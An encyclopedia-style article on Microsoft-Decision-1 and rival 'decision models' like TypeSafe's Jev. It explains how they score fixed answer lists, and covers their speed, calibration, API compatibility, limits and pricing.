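# Microsoft-Decision-1, Microsoft's model for scoring fixed choices

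## What it means for a model to score answers instead of writing them

Microsoft-Decision-1, an AI model that Microsoft released on 9 October 2026, scores a fixed list of answers instead of writing its own. For example, a program might need to send a customer's help-desk ticket to billing, engineering or support. The program gives the model the ticket, a question and the three permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for each, such as 0.91 for billing, 0.06 for engineering and 0.03 for support. Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*, uses the same three teams as an example and notes that the user gets a number but no reason for it.

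A decision model returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no free text. The text or data it judges, here the ticket, is called the state. The company TypeSafe opened the category in September 2026 with a model named Jev, only weeks before Microsoft entered it. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, attributes their appeal to speed, pricing based only on input, and probabilities that other software can act on.

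For a programmer, the closest comparison is the "if" statement. Ordinary code can branch on anything it can compute, such as whether an order comes to more than 100 dollars, but not on whether a message is angry. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) describes a decision model as supplying that missing judgment, while the code determines what happens next. *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft's model is not meant for conversation, translation, summaries or other open-ended writing.

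Microsoft started from Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that writes text, and trained it further to score options, according to the company's announcement, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026). Qwen3.5-9B comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and has open weights, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. A model used as a starting point is called a base model, and the further training that adapts it to a task is called post-training.

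### Why writing takes longer than scoring

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. From the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run through the whole network is a forward pass. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) describes the sequence: one pass reads the entire prompt in parallel, and every later pass produces a single new token. Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues (2026), in *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making*, write the probability of a reply of L tokens as a product:

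$$p(w_1,\dots,w_L \mid X)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(w_\ell \mid X, w_1,\dots,w_{\ell-1})$$

Here X is the prompt and each w is one token. Every factor depends on the tokens before it, so the passes have to run one after another.

Most of the wait comes from reading memory rather than doing arithmetic. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch the network's parameters from memory. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), it uses them once before moving on to the next token, while its arithmetic units sit idle. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) calculates the resulting speed limit for a model of 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on a single Nvidia H100. The chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all 70 gigabytes takes about 21 milliseconds, which limits one reply to 48 tokens a second. Operators can serve many users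 with each read of the parameters, but that does not shorten anyone's wait.

*A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) gives a usable approximation for the total:

$$T \approx T_{\text{read}} + o \cdot T_{\text{token}}$$

The first term is the time to read the prompt, o is the number of tokens in the reply, and the last factor is the time to generate each token. At 21 milliseconds a token, a 60-token paragraph on why the ticket belongs with billing adds about 1.3 seconds, while the word "billing" alone adds a few hundredths of a second. The program that routes the ticket can use only that word, and it first has to find it in the paragraph.

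*What is Jev?* (2026), a page on Jevals, a site that tests decision models, includes a recorded example in which a customer complains that a third payout in a week has bounced and that two contractors need their money by Friday. The request contains four questions: which team should take the ticket, whether it needs a reply the same day, how frustrated the customer is, and whether the customer wants a refund. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote four short lines of text in 1.38 seconds. In 0.45 seconds, Jev returned four sets of probabilities, including 0.97 for billing.

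That is one recording, and it somewhat overstates the decision model's speed advantage, because a careful programmer would tell the language model to answer in one word. Jevals measured typical response times across its own test boards of 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models and 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev, so Jev was only slightly faster than the quickest language model. These times include network delay, which no change to the model can remove.

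A program can also fail to find the answer in a model's text. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) asked the open-weights model Qwen3.6-27B to sort 600 customer requests into 150 categories, replying in a set format with the label of the category it chose. It scored 68.3%. In 160 of the replies it had copied out the category's description after the label, and the program reading the replies did not recognise the result. The score rose to 90.7% when Rafe and Das accepted such replies, and was 91.2% when they ignored the written text and compared the probabilities that the same network gave to the labels. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the format rather than the model's judgment. How often this happens depends on the model. Google's Gemma-4-31B left fewer than 1% of its answers unusable on any test, while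 Mistral-Small-24B copied out the descriptions in 382 of 498 answers on a test of recognising emotions. Developers can prevent the parsing problem by forcing a model's text into a fixed format, but this does not make a probability in that text trustworthy.

A model that does not write also cannot reason in writing before it answers. This hardly matters for sorting requests. Qwen3.6-27B got 92.8% of the same 600 right when allowed to reason for up to 8,192 tokens before replying. It matters more when the answer depends on a chain of steps. Rafe and Das cite a study that used Jev to grade other systems' output, where Jev fell further behind a stronger model on judgments that required checking a derivation of several steps.

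### Agents and accumulated delay

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. It varies from request to request, so testers usually report the median, the middle value over many requests. A half-second difference matters little to a person reading a chatbot's reply, but it becomes important in an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with little human input between steps.

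An agent handling a refund may have to decide whether the message is a refund request, which database to search, whether the search has found enough, and whether a person should take the case. Each decision is a choice from a short list and has to wait for the one before it. In Jaloza's example, adding 100 milliseconds to each of 20 consecutive decisions makes the whole task two seconds slower. If the agent instead wrote a 60-token paragraph for each decision, as in the example above, the delay would be about 25 seconds. Microsoft (2026), writing about the model's November successor, describes hundreds of such decisions in one workflow.

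Under the proposed division of labour, a decision model chooses what happens next, and a language model writes the text that somebody has to read. Microsoft extends the idea to testing. When one AI system grades another, it often has only a short question to answer, such as whether the agent followed the policy. Kim and Qardahji (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, observe that a language model writes a paragraph when the developer often wants only the verdict and how sure the grader is.

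### Accuracy and calibration

The model's confidence matters as much as its answer. If billing scores 0.97, the program can forward the ticket at once, but if it scores 0.41, the program should ask a person. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and the format doesn't ensure that, since any model can produce three numbers that add up to one. Rahimi and colleagues explicitly note that a valid set of probabilities may still be systematically too high or too low.

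A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are right. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of all answers that are right, regardless of their probabilities.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into groups by their stated probability, takes the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

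$$\text{ECE}=\frac{n_1|\bar{c}_1-\bar{a}_1|+n_2|\bar{c}_2-\bar{a}_2|+\dots+n_B|\bar{c}_B-\bar{a}_B|}{N}$$

The N answers are divided into B groups. Group b contains n_b answers. Their average stated probability is c̄_b, and a fraction ā_b of them are correct. Zero is a perfect result.

In an invented example with 100 tickets, the model assigns its answer a 90% probability on 60 tickets, and 48 of those answers (80%) are right. It assigns its answer a 60% probability on the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right.

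| Stated probability | Tickets | Right | Share right | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, so the stated probabilities are off by eight percentage points on average. Comparing only the overall averages, without grouping the answers, would understate this error. The average stated probability is 78% and the accuracy is 74%, a gap of just four points, because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other.

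A model can have high accuracy and poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model sends 95 of 100 tickets to the right team but assigns its choice a probability of 60% every time. Its calibration error is 0.35, and a program that forwards only tickets above 80% would send all of them to a person. Now suppose that the tickets divide evenly among the three teams and that a second model picks a team at random, assigning its choice a probability of 33% each time. It is right about a third of the time, so its calibration error is close to zero, but its choices are useless for routing tickets.

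On the 150-category test, Rafe and Das found that Kev-9B, an open decision model, was right 85% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.377. Most of that error must have come from stated probabilities that were too low, because a model that is right 85% of the time can overstate its probabilities by at most 15 points on average. The cause was a setting called the temperature, which flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities without changing their order. Kev-9B's developer had fitted it on questions with few options, and the fitted value did not suit questions with 150. Neutralising the temperature reduced the error to 0.051 without changing any answers.

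The multilingual version of Laya, another open decision model, shows the reverse. It got 0.5% of the requests right, slightly worse than guessing, but its calibration error was 0.031. The 150 category descriptions did not fit into the small space Laya allows for options, so the model had little information for choosing between them, and its probabilities were suitably low.

A calibration error is therefore of little use in judging a model without an accuracy figure beside it. The error also depends on how the tester groups the answers. Rafe and Das use ten groups of equal size and look only at the probability of the top answer, and grouping the same answers differently can give a different error. The same model's error can also vary with the kind of question. In their tests, Jev's error was 0.032 on the customer requests and 0.251 on a set of social-science tasks, such as judging how polite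 a message is.

### Older text classifiers

Spam filters have assigned probabilities to a fixed list of answers for decades. BERT, a language network that Google published in 2018, became a standard basis for text classifiers. A developer adds a small output layer with one output for each label and trains the network on examples that people have labelled. The resulting classifier processes a ticket in one forward pass and returns a probability for each team.

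Such a classifier cannot take on a new label without retraining. If the company splits billing into invoices and refunds, someone has to collect labelled tickets for the two new teams and train the classifier again. In the notation of Rahimi and colleagues, a conventional classifier computes p(Y | s), the probability of an answer Y given the state s, with the task and its labels largely settled during development. A decision model computes p(Y | s, q, A), where the question q and the list of answers A are part of the input, so the developer can describe the two new teams in plain words in the next request.

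Earlier methods could also take new labels in plain words. From 2019, researchers adapted models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave such a model the ticket and a statement like "this is about billing", and measured how strongly the ticket supported the statement. This method needs no labelled examples, but it does poorly on long lists of labels. One such classifier got 50.7% on the 150-category test, where Jev got 91.3%. Large language models also accept new labels in plain words, and Google's Gemma-4-31B scored higher than Jev on that test, with 94.2%. The ability to take new labels therefore distinguishes decision models from trained classifiers but not from language models. The reasons to choose a decision model over a language model would be speed, cost and the quality of the probabilities.

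Trained classifiers are still useful. Trained on the task's own labelled examples, BERT reached 94.0% on the same requests, and DeBERTa, a later network of the same family, reached 95.3%. Rafe and Das found that the trained DeBERTa also beat Jev on most of their other tasks. A company with thousands of correctly routed tickets and a list of teams that seldom changes would probably do better to train its own classifier. Decision models are more attractive when there are no such records, or when the questions change too often to keep retraining a classifier.

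## Jev and the first decision models, September to October 2026

TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, released Jev in mid-September 2026. The founder's announcement is dated 14 September, but Witteveen (2026), in *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions*, and most other accounts put the release on the 15th. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded the company in 2024 and worked on it for two years without publicity. Copes puts its early funding at $40 million.

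Almeida, the chief executive, had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI (Databricks, *Diogo Almeida*). At OpenAI, Almeida helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its replies and led to ChatGPT. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) asks why models that have been so good at chat for years have automated so little. Almeida's proposed answer is that chat models produce text for people, whereas software needs a definite value it can act on.

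TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model. The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which contrasts a fast, intuitive System 1 with a slow, deliberate System 2. Jevals gives filtering spam and assigning a ticket to a team as examples of fast thinking.

### What TypeSafe disclosed about the method

Almeida names three new components: the network's architecture, a way to produce all the outputs in parallel, and a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions.

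The parallel part is the easiest to see from outside. A request contains one state and any number of questions, and Jev scores each question without access to the answers to the others. In one example that Jevals recorded, a coding agent had the task of fixing a failing login test and wanted to run a command that forcibly replaces the main copy of a project's code. The request asked four things about that command:

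| Question | Jev's answer |
|---|---|
| Should the agent run it, ask first, or be blocked? | Ask 0.50, block 0.49 |
| Does the task need this command? | Yes 0.23 |
| Can it overwrite work that other people rely on? | Yes 0.91 |
| Does it send anything over the network? | Yes 0.98 |

The answers came back together in 0.42 seconds and cost about two thousandths of a cent. The questions are independent, so the answers may not agree with each other, and the programmer has to write the rule that combines them. A program that used only the top answer to the first question would ask for permission, though that answer led by only 0.01. A program that also blocked any command with more than a 0.9 chance of overwriting other people's work would stop this one.

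TypeSafe has said less about the training. Almeida contrasts it with two established methods, which reward a model for replies that human raters prefer or for outputs that a program can verify. TypeSafe's method is supposed to reward honest probabilities. The company has not published the reward, but a textbook penalty shows how such training could work. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability p, and "yes" turns out to be right in a fraction q of similar cases. The penalty is the squared distance between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. On average it comes to:

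$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The model cannot change the last term, so it minimizes its average penalty by stating p = q. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for a stated probability of 0.7 and 0.30 for a stated probability of 1.0. A reward that only counted right answers would be the same for both. TypeSafe may use this penalty, another with the same property, or something different.

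Almeida explains "calibrated" as meaning that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. That is weaker than calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time at 90% confidence, and 50% of the time at 80% confidence, would fit that description but be badly overconfident.

Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reported on 20 September that TypeSafe had also published no weights, no scores on public benchmarks and no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and limits. Rašić's *Analyzing Jev, a new AI model* (2026) adds that there was no research paper and that nobody outside TypeSafe knew the model's size. Published accounts of how Jev works internally are therefore guesses.

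### Speed, price and valuation

TypeSafe reports that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models. Almeida says Jev is 40 to 200 times faster for the same quality of answer. The company ran its tests mostly from laptops on the American West Coast, near its servers, which keeps network delay low.

Outside measurements support Almeida's range of times for Jev better than the factor of 200. Jevals' times for Jev fall within that range, but Jev's lead over the six language models on the same boards, all of them fast, ran only from about 10% to a factor of five. A factor of 200 would require comparing Jev with a much slower model, probably one that reasons at length before it answers.

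Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. Microsoft set the same price for Microsoft-Decision-1 in October. Almeida compares this with $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens for language models, which makes Jev roughly 5 to 240 times cheaper before output charges. But Jevals found that 1,000 decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the language models, so the cheapest language model cost slightly less than Jev. Almeida also concedes that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidized.

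On 9 October, the day Microsoft released its model, TypeSafe announced that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, according to *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (TypeSafe AI, 2026), the company also claimed a third of the Fortune 500 as users, but it did not define use, which could mean anything from a company-wide system to one team's trial. At Jev's list price, TypeSafe receives $42,000 for a trillion input tokens, so investors were presumably paying for enormous growth in volume, or for the further models and business features that TypeSafe plans.

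### The claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or invented as fact. Almeida writes that Jev can't do this, but TypeSafe can guarantee only that Jev returns answers the programmer has listed, in the expected data type. Jev will therefore never invent a fourth team for a company that has three. Almeida calls an error of that kind mathematically impossible and points out that a single counter-example would refute the claim.

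An answer from the list can still be wrong. In Rafe and Das's 150-category test, Jev mislabeled about 52 of the 600 customer requests, always in the correct format. Such errors are arguably harder to catch than garbled replies, because the receiving program fails visibly on a garbled reply but accepts a wrong label.

The list of options may also lack a right answer. The probabilities for a choice question have to add up to one, so if the options are billing, engineering and sales, the model has to divide the probability among them even for a complaint about a lost parcel. Jevals advises adding an "other" option for this reason. Jev also returns probabilities for questions beyond its ability, such as whether an invoice dated 3 August is more than 60 days old. According to Botmonster Tech, TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic.

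Deutscher makes a more careful claim, that applications can use Jev's confidence figure to limit the damage from hallucinations. This works only if the figure is low when Jev is wrong, which a developer has to check by testing on the application's own data.

### Reproductions and rivals

Developers started copying Jev almost at once. Botmonster Tech counted more than 3,000 projects exploring it on the code-sharing site GitHub within five days. PyTorchKR's *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a Korean survey of open models similar to Jev, describes a public tracker with 66 entries, most of them attempts to reproduce Jev.

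Eighteen of the entries involve no training. They run an existing language model over the state once and read off the probabilities it gives to the permitted answers, without generating a written reply. This reproduces the form of Jev's answers and much of its speed, but not its training or calibration. Another 33 entries do train a model, typically by adding a small output layer to an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. These include Kev and Laya, whose calibration problems Rafe and Das documented. None of the 33 implements TypeSafe's training method. Four more entries use diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of working from left to right. One of these, LocalJev, came from GitHub Next, the research group at Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub.

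Copies of Jev soon came close to it on some measures. On 20 September, the best open reproduction trailed Jev by 0.7 points out of 100 on the JevBench leaderboard, according to Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026). JevBench scores decision models on a combination of accuracy, calibration, speed and cost.

Established companies followed with their own decision models. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists the main ones as Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API, in that order. Amazon's cloud division and the analytics company PostHog also released decision models.

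The AI search company Perplexity offers a version of Decider with 27 billion parameters. Liquid AI sells d1 in a standard version and a stronger one called d1-ultra. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released Clef on 1 October. Cloudflare built Clef by further training a Qwen model, as Microsoft did for its own model, and published the weights under a licence that permits commercial use. Unlike Jev, Clef accepts images.

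These products respond differently to the same request, even though each takes a question and a list of answers. hev mind's *Jev has company* (2026) used several of them to improve search results. For each query, a keyword search found 30 documents, and the decision model had to put the most relevant at the top. The score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for a better order in the first ten places.

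Decider scored 0.5015 when asked to choose among all 30 documents, about the same as Jev's 0.5009, and cost $0.40 per 1,000 queries against Jev's $0.54. Jev was the fastest of the group, handling a batch of 30 in a median of 192 milliseconds. When the request contained a separate question about each document, Decider's quality again matched Jev's, but its cost rose to $11.59. The smaller version of Clef scored 0.498 with one document per request but only 0.283 with all 30 at once, which was worse than the keyword order it was supposed to improve. A company that switches decision models may therefore have to redesign its requests, even if the interface looks the same.

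OpenAI's Decisions API ran on the company's GPT-6 Luna model when Saha tested it. The test used 100 logs of an agent that handled apartment rentals, and each model had to flag the logs that contained a failure, such as a booking that did not go through. Saha wanted at least 80% of the flagged logs to contain a real failure and at least 80% of the failures to be flagged. OpenAI's service, Decider and d1-ultra could meet both conditions with a suitable cut-off, but Jev, the standard d1 and the smaller Clef could not. Because the test covered only 100 logs from a single application, the results are a reason to test the newer models but do not establish a general ranking.

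Two weeks after releasing its own decision model, Microsoft was also selling a direct competitor from OpenAI on the same platform. OpenAI's service arrived on 22 October in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for building and running AI applications, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) announced general availability the next day. The service takes text, images and structured data and returns a probability, a choice or a score.

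### Arize's comparison of eight models

Two days before Microsoft's release, Arize AI published a comparison of eight decision models, including Jev, Kev, d1 and Clef. Arize sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications, and had already built Jev into it as a grader. It therefore has a commercial interest in persuading developers to run such tests, but no obvious interest in which model wins.

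Bennett's *Decision model benchmark* (2026) compared the models in a three-round knockout. In the first round, they had to detect hallucinations in RAGTruth, a public collection of answers that language models wrote from source documents, in which human annotators marked the unsupported statements. In the second, they had to grade the output of language models using Phoenix, Arize's open-source testing tool. In the final, they had to pick the right tool or skill for an agent.

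The leading models were close in accuracy but differed more in response time, cost, sensitivity to the wording of a question, and where customers can run them. Bennett's overall results favoured the 27-billion-parameter version of Clef.

The sensitivity to wording is the most troubling result, because most of the models gave inconsistent answers when Bennett reversed the question. A model that gives a 90% probability of yes to "Do the documents support this answer?" should give about 10% to "Does this answer contain unsupported claims?" If it answers yes to both, it has contradicted itself, and a program that receives only one of the answers can't detect the contradiction. A developer who rewrites a question for clarity could therefore change which cases the software blocks, even if the cut-off stays the same.

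Almeida lists consistency among Jev's advantages over language models, saying that it gives similar answers to similar inputs. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, based 15% of its index of decision models on a consistency test of 120 questions with reordered options, swapped labels and negated wording.

### Whether a decision model is only a classifier

Many specialists saw little new in Jev. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) quotes a common reaction on social media, that Jev is "just a fine-tuned BERT". Rašić suspected that TypeSafe had taken the BERT approach, made the network much larger, and added written instructions and reinforcement learning. Witteveen describes Jev as a revival of classification with modern pretrained models. Others disputed who came first. *Die Bauchgefühl-KI* (Eggers, 2026), a favourable review by a German data journalist,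 gained a note one day after publication about the researcher Nandakishor Mukkunnoth, who reports having built such models a year earlier.

The usual reply is that Jev, unlike BERT, needs no labelled examples. Molas, who rejects TypeSafe's claims about calibration, accepts this point and calls Jev a universal classifier. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) at first thought the same thing would be easy to build, but was surprised by how well Jev worked. Raschka still expects a classifier built for one narrow, well-defined problem to do at least as well as Jev on it.

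The scores of ordinary language models, which also need no labelled examples, are better evidence for the sceptics. Jev scored 57.91 on a community index of 38 benchmarks, summarised by PyTorchKR. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 57.33 with no further training, just a different way of reading out its answers. If the index is a fair guide, most of Jev's accuracy is available from an ordinary language model. That would help explain how about ten companies released something similar within weeks without knowing how TypeSafe had trained its model.

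## The release of 9 October 2026: inputs, outputs and price

Microsoft announced Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October 2026 in a post on Command Line, its publication for software developers. The byline names Achint Srivastava, a vice president of software engineering in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, but the post's metadata names Jaloza. Srivastava recommended the model for routing, classification, prioritization, verification and workflow control, and claimed that it beat language models and other decision models on accuracy and speed. According to *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean guide to the launch, Microsoft added Jev to its accuracy comparison only when it revised the post.

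### Where and when customers could use it

The model was available in Microsoft Foundry from the first day. Its model card there gives 8 October as the release date, a day before the announcement. Access through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account, was still "coming soon" on 9 October. On 12 October, Park listed the model as available there, and *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) did the same a day later.

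Nopanen, who deployed the model and wrote about it on 12 October, found it listed on the model card as version 1 and generally available. There has been some confusion about whether Microsoft released it as a preview, which usually lacks the guarantees that come with general availability. Kim and Qardahji used the words "public preview" on 18 November to describe a new feature, the use of the model as a judge in Foundry Evaluations, Microsoft's testing service. Any account that puts the model itself in public preview since 9 October conflicts with the card.

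To use the model in Foundry, a customer first creates and names a deployment and decides where Microsoft may process the data. "Global Standard" allows processing in any supported region, while "Data Zone Standard" keeps it within a broad area such as the European zone. Nopanen's Foundry account was based in Sweden, so the European zone was available. Nopanen chose the global option because it is usually cheaper and the test data was harmless, but would choose differently for customer data.

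### One request and its answer

A request contains the state, the name of the deployment, and one or more questions. Each question has a type, an instruction in plain words, and criteria that describe the permitted answers. The state can be ordinary text or JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields.

Microsoft's documentation, as Park reproduces it, uses a one-line support ticket as the state: "The API returns 500 on every call." An API lets one program call another, and a server returns the code 500 when it has an internal error. The question is which team should handle the ticket. The criteria assign charges, invoices and refunds to billing, bugs and outages to engineering, and how-to and account questions to support. Without these descriptions, the name "support" could suggest that the team handles any customer problem, including outages.

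The documentation suggests also asking, in the same request, how severe the problem is and whether the customer has been in touch about it before. If the severity question uses the four levels that Nopanen mentions, the request covers all three question types. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Type | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this ticket? | `choice` | Engineering, with probabilities of 0.92 for engineering, 0.06 for support and 0.02 for billing |
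| How severe is the problem? | `score` | 1.9, with probabilities of 0.1 for cosmetic, 0.2 for minor, 0.4 for major and 0.3 for critical |
| Is this a repeat contact? | `noul` | 0.15 |

A choice question returns the selected option and a probability for every option. A yes/no question, called "noul" in the interface, returns one number, the probability of yes. A score question returns a position on an ordered scale and a probability for each level. The response lists each answer under the name the developer gave the question. It also includes the deployed model's name and the number of tokens used.

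The third answer in the table means little, because one line about a failing API contains no evidence about earlier contacts and the model has to return a probability anyway. A developer could include the customer's recent tickets in the state, which is one reason to send JSON instead of a bare message. It might be better to look up the earlier tickets with ordinary code and use the model only for questions that need judgment, such as whether an old ticket describes the same fault.

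For choice questions, Nopanen recommends adding an option such as "cannot tell" for cases where the evidence is missing. A yes/no question has no such option, so a probability of 0.5 could mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. A developer who needs to tell these cases apart can turn the question into a choice between "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

### How the score is calculated

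The interface numbers the levels of a scale from zero, so cosmetic is 0, minor is 1, major is 2 and critical is 3. The score is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

$$0(0.1)+1(0.2)+2(0.4)+3(0.3)=1.9$$

Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) gives the same definition for OpenAI's competing service.

A score of 1.9 is just below "major". But very different sets of probabilities can produce the same score. Suppose a second ticket has a 0.55 probability of being minor and a 0.45 probability of being critical, with nothing for the other two levels:

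$$1(0.55)+3(0.45)=1.9$$

This ticket is almost certainly not "major", although its score corresponds to that level. If the company wakes an engineer at night whenever the probability of "critical" is above 0.4, it should do so for the second ticket but not the first. A program that reads only the score cannot make this distinction, so it also has to read the probability of each level.

Averaging the levels also treats them as evenly spaced, with the step from cosmetic to minor equal to the step from major to critical. Companies seldom see their own incidents that way. The developer can correct this by replacing the level numbers with estimated costs. If a cosmetic fault costs nothing, a minor one 1 unit, a major one 10 and a critical one 100, the first ticket has an expected cost of 34.2 and the second 45.55. The second ticket would then go ahead of the first, though their scores were identical.

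According to Park, Microsoft recommends using scores to rank cases and set thresholds, not as absolute grades. This is sensible because the score depends on the scale. If the developer adds a fifth level above "critical", the same ticket may get a different score even though its seriousness has not changed.

### Several questions about the same material

Combining questions spares the program from sending the same ticket three times. Microsoft shows this in two worked examples.

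In a tutorial of 3 November, Microsoft (2026) builds an adviser that decides whether a company should upgrade a piece of software. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 searches for release notes and security warnings and writes a summary. Microsoft-Decision-1 reads the evidence and answers whether to upgrade, why, and how urgently. The model writes no text, so the reason it gives must be one the developer listed in advance.

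Microsoft-Decision-1 does no searching of its own, so the quality of these answers depends on the agent's search. If the agent misses a security warning, the model could return a high probability that no upgrade is necessary, and its answer would not show that a warning had been missed. Microsoft instructs the agent not to treat missing evidence as proof that a version is safe, and to say when it is unclear whether a warning applies.

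The other example, published on 22 October, helps sales staff choose which customer to contact. It asks the model which action fits each account and how much priority the account deserves (Microsoft, 2026). The actions include contacting the customer now, clarifying the requirements, waiting, and asking a person to review the case. Ordinary code handles some decisions instead of the model. One fictional customer has asked not to be contacted until 23 October, and code enforces that request however large the possible deal, because the model could otherwise weigh the customer's wishes against the deal's value.

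### Compatibility with Jev

Microsoft copied the format of its requests almost exactly from TypeSafe. Park compared the documentation of the two products and found the same fields for the state and the questions, the same three question types, and even the same ending, "systemone", on the address to which programs send their requests. That ending comes from TypeSafe's name for its category of model. OpenAI's service asks similar questions but uses other names:

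| Part of the request | Jev | Microsoft-Decision-1 | OpenAI's Decisions API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material to judge | `state` | `state` | `input` |
| Yes/no question | `noul` | `noul` | `predicate` |
| Choice question | `choice` | `choice` | `choice` |
| Question on a scale | `score` | `score` | `score` |

A developer should therefore be able to send a request written for Jev to Microsoft after changing only the address, the login details and the model's name. Microsoft's tutorial supports this, as its sample code imports TypeSafe's Python library and gives it Microsoft's address, a Microsoft access token and the name of the deployment.

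Microsoft thus gained some ready-made software for its model. TypeSafe had published a library for TypeScript, a programming language common in web development, and Kempé used GitHub Copilot to convert it to C# within two days of discovering Jev (*TypeSafe's Jev AI Model in .NET*, 2026). A program that uses such a library could presumably switch to Microsoft's model as easily as the one in the tutorial, if the library lets the user change the address. Liquid AI had also made d1 compatible with Jev, so when Microsoft released its model, developers could send much the same request to models from three companies.

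The responses are less certain to match. Jev returns a field called "confidence", which Park could not find in Microsoft's documentation. A program that uses this field to decide when to involve a person might fail after the switch, or never involve one.

Jev and Microsoft's model can also return different probabilities even though their formats match. If Jev gives correct routing decisions an average probability of 0.9 and Microsoft's model gives them 0.8, a program that automatically forwards tickets above 0.85 would send far more of them to people after the switch. A company that switches has to choose a new cut-off, the probability above which its software acts without further review. It also has to do this if it keeps its code but connects the deployment to another version of Microsoft's model.

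### Limits on input and use

Microsoft-Decision-1 accepts only text, unlike OpenAI's service and Clef. To judge a photograph of a damaged parcel, a developer would first need another model to describe the image in text, and the decision would not account for any details the description left out.

One request can contain up to 32,768 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words. This is plenty for a support ticket or a contract of ordinary length. It may be too little for the full log of an agent that has worked for hours, especially if the log includes the documents the agent read. The developer would then have to shorten the log or judge it in pieces, and either could separate a mistake from the evidence needed to recognize it.

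Microsoft optimized the model for English and evaluated it in more than 20 other languages, but Nopanen, who writes for customers in the Nordic countries, notes that Finnish and Swedish are not among them. Because the underlying Qwen model can read many more languages than Microsoft tested, a Finnish ticket will produce an answer that looks normal, though its accuracy and calibration may be worse. Nopanen advises customers to test the model on data in their own language first.

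Microsoft has not released the weights, so customers can't run the model on their own computers, as they can with Clef or Qwen itself. They have to send their data to Microsoft or through OpenRouter. For a hospital or a bank, this could rule the model out regardless of its accuracy.

In the model card, Microsoft also warns against relying solely on the model for automated decisions in employment, credit, housing, healthcare or legal matters. A bank might therefore use the model to send loan applications to the right department, but should not reject an applicant solely because of a low score. The line between sorting and rejecting is not always clear. If a model ranks 500 job applications and a recruiter has time to read only the first 50, the model has in effect rejected the other 450.

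The lack of explanations makes such uses harder still. American lenders, for example, have to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, and a probability does not include any. A developer could ask the model to choose from a list of standard reasons, but its choice would answer a separate question and might not identify what lowered the first score.

### What the model costs

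At launch, Microsoft charged $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Suppose that a company checks 1,000 replies from its customer-service agent, and that each request contains 1,500 tokens, including the questions:

$$1{,}000\times1{,}500\times\frac{0.042}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.063$$

The company pays 6.3 cents for all 1,000 checks, or $63 for a million. A request that fills all 32,768 tokens costs about a seventh of a cent. At the prices Almeida gives for language models, the input for the same 1,000 checks would cost between 30 cents and $15. Compared with the cheapest of these models, the saving would be negligible for a company that runs 1,000 checks a month but noticeable for one that runs millions a day.

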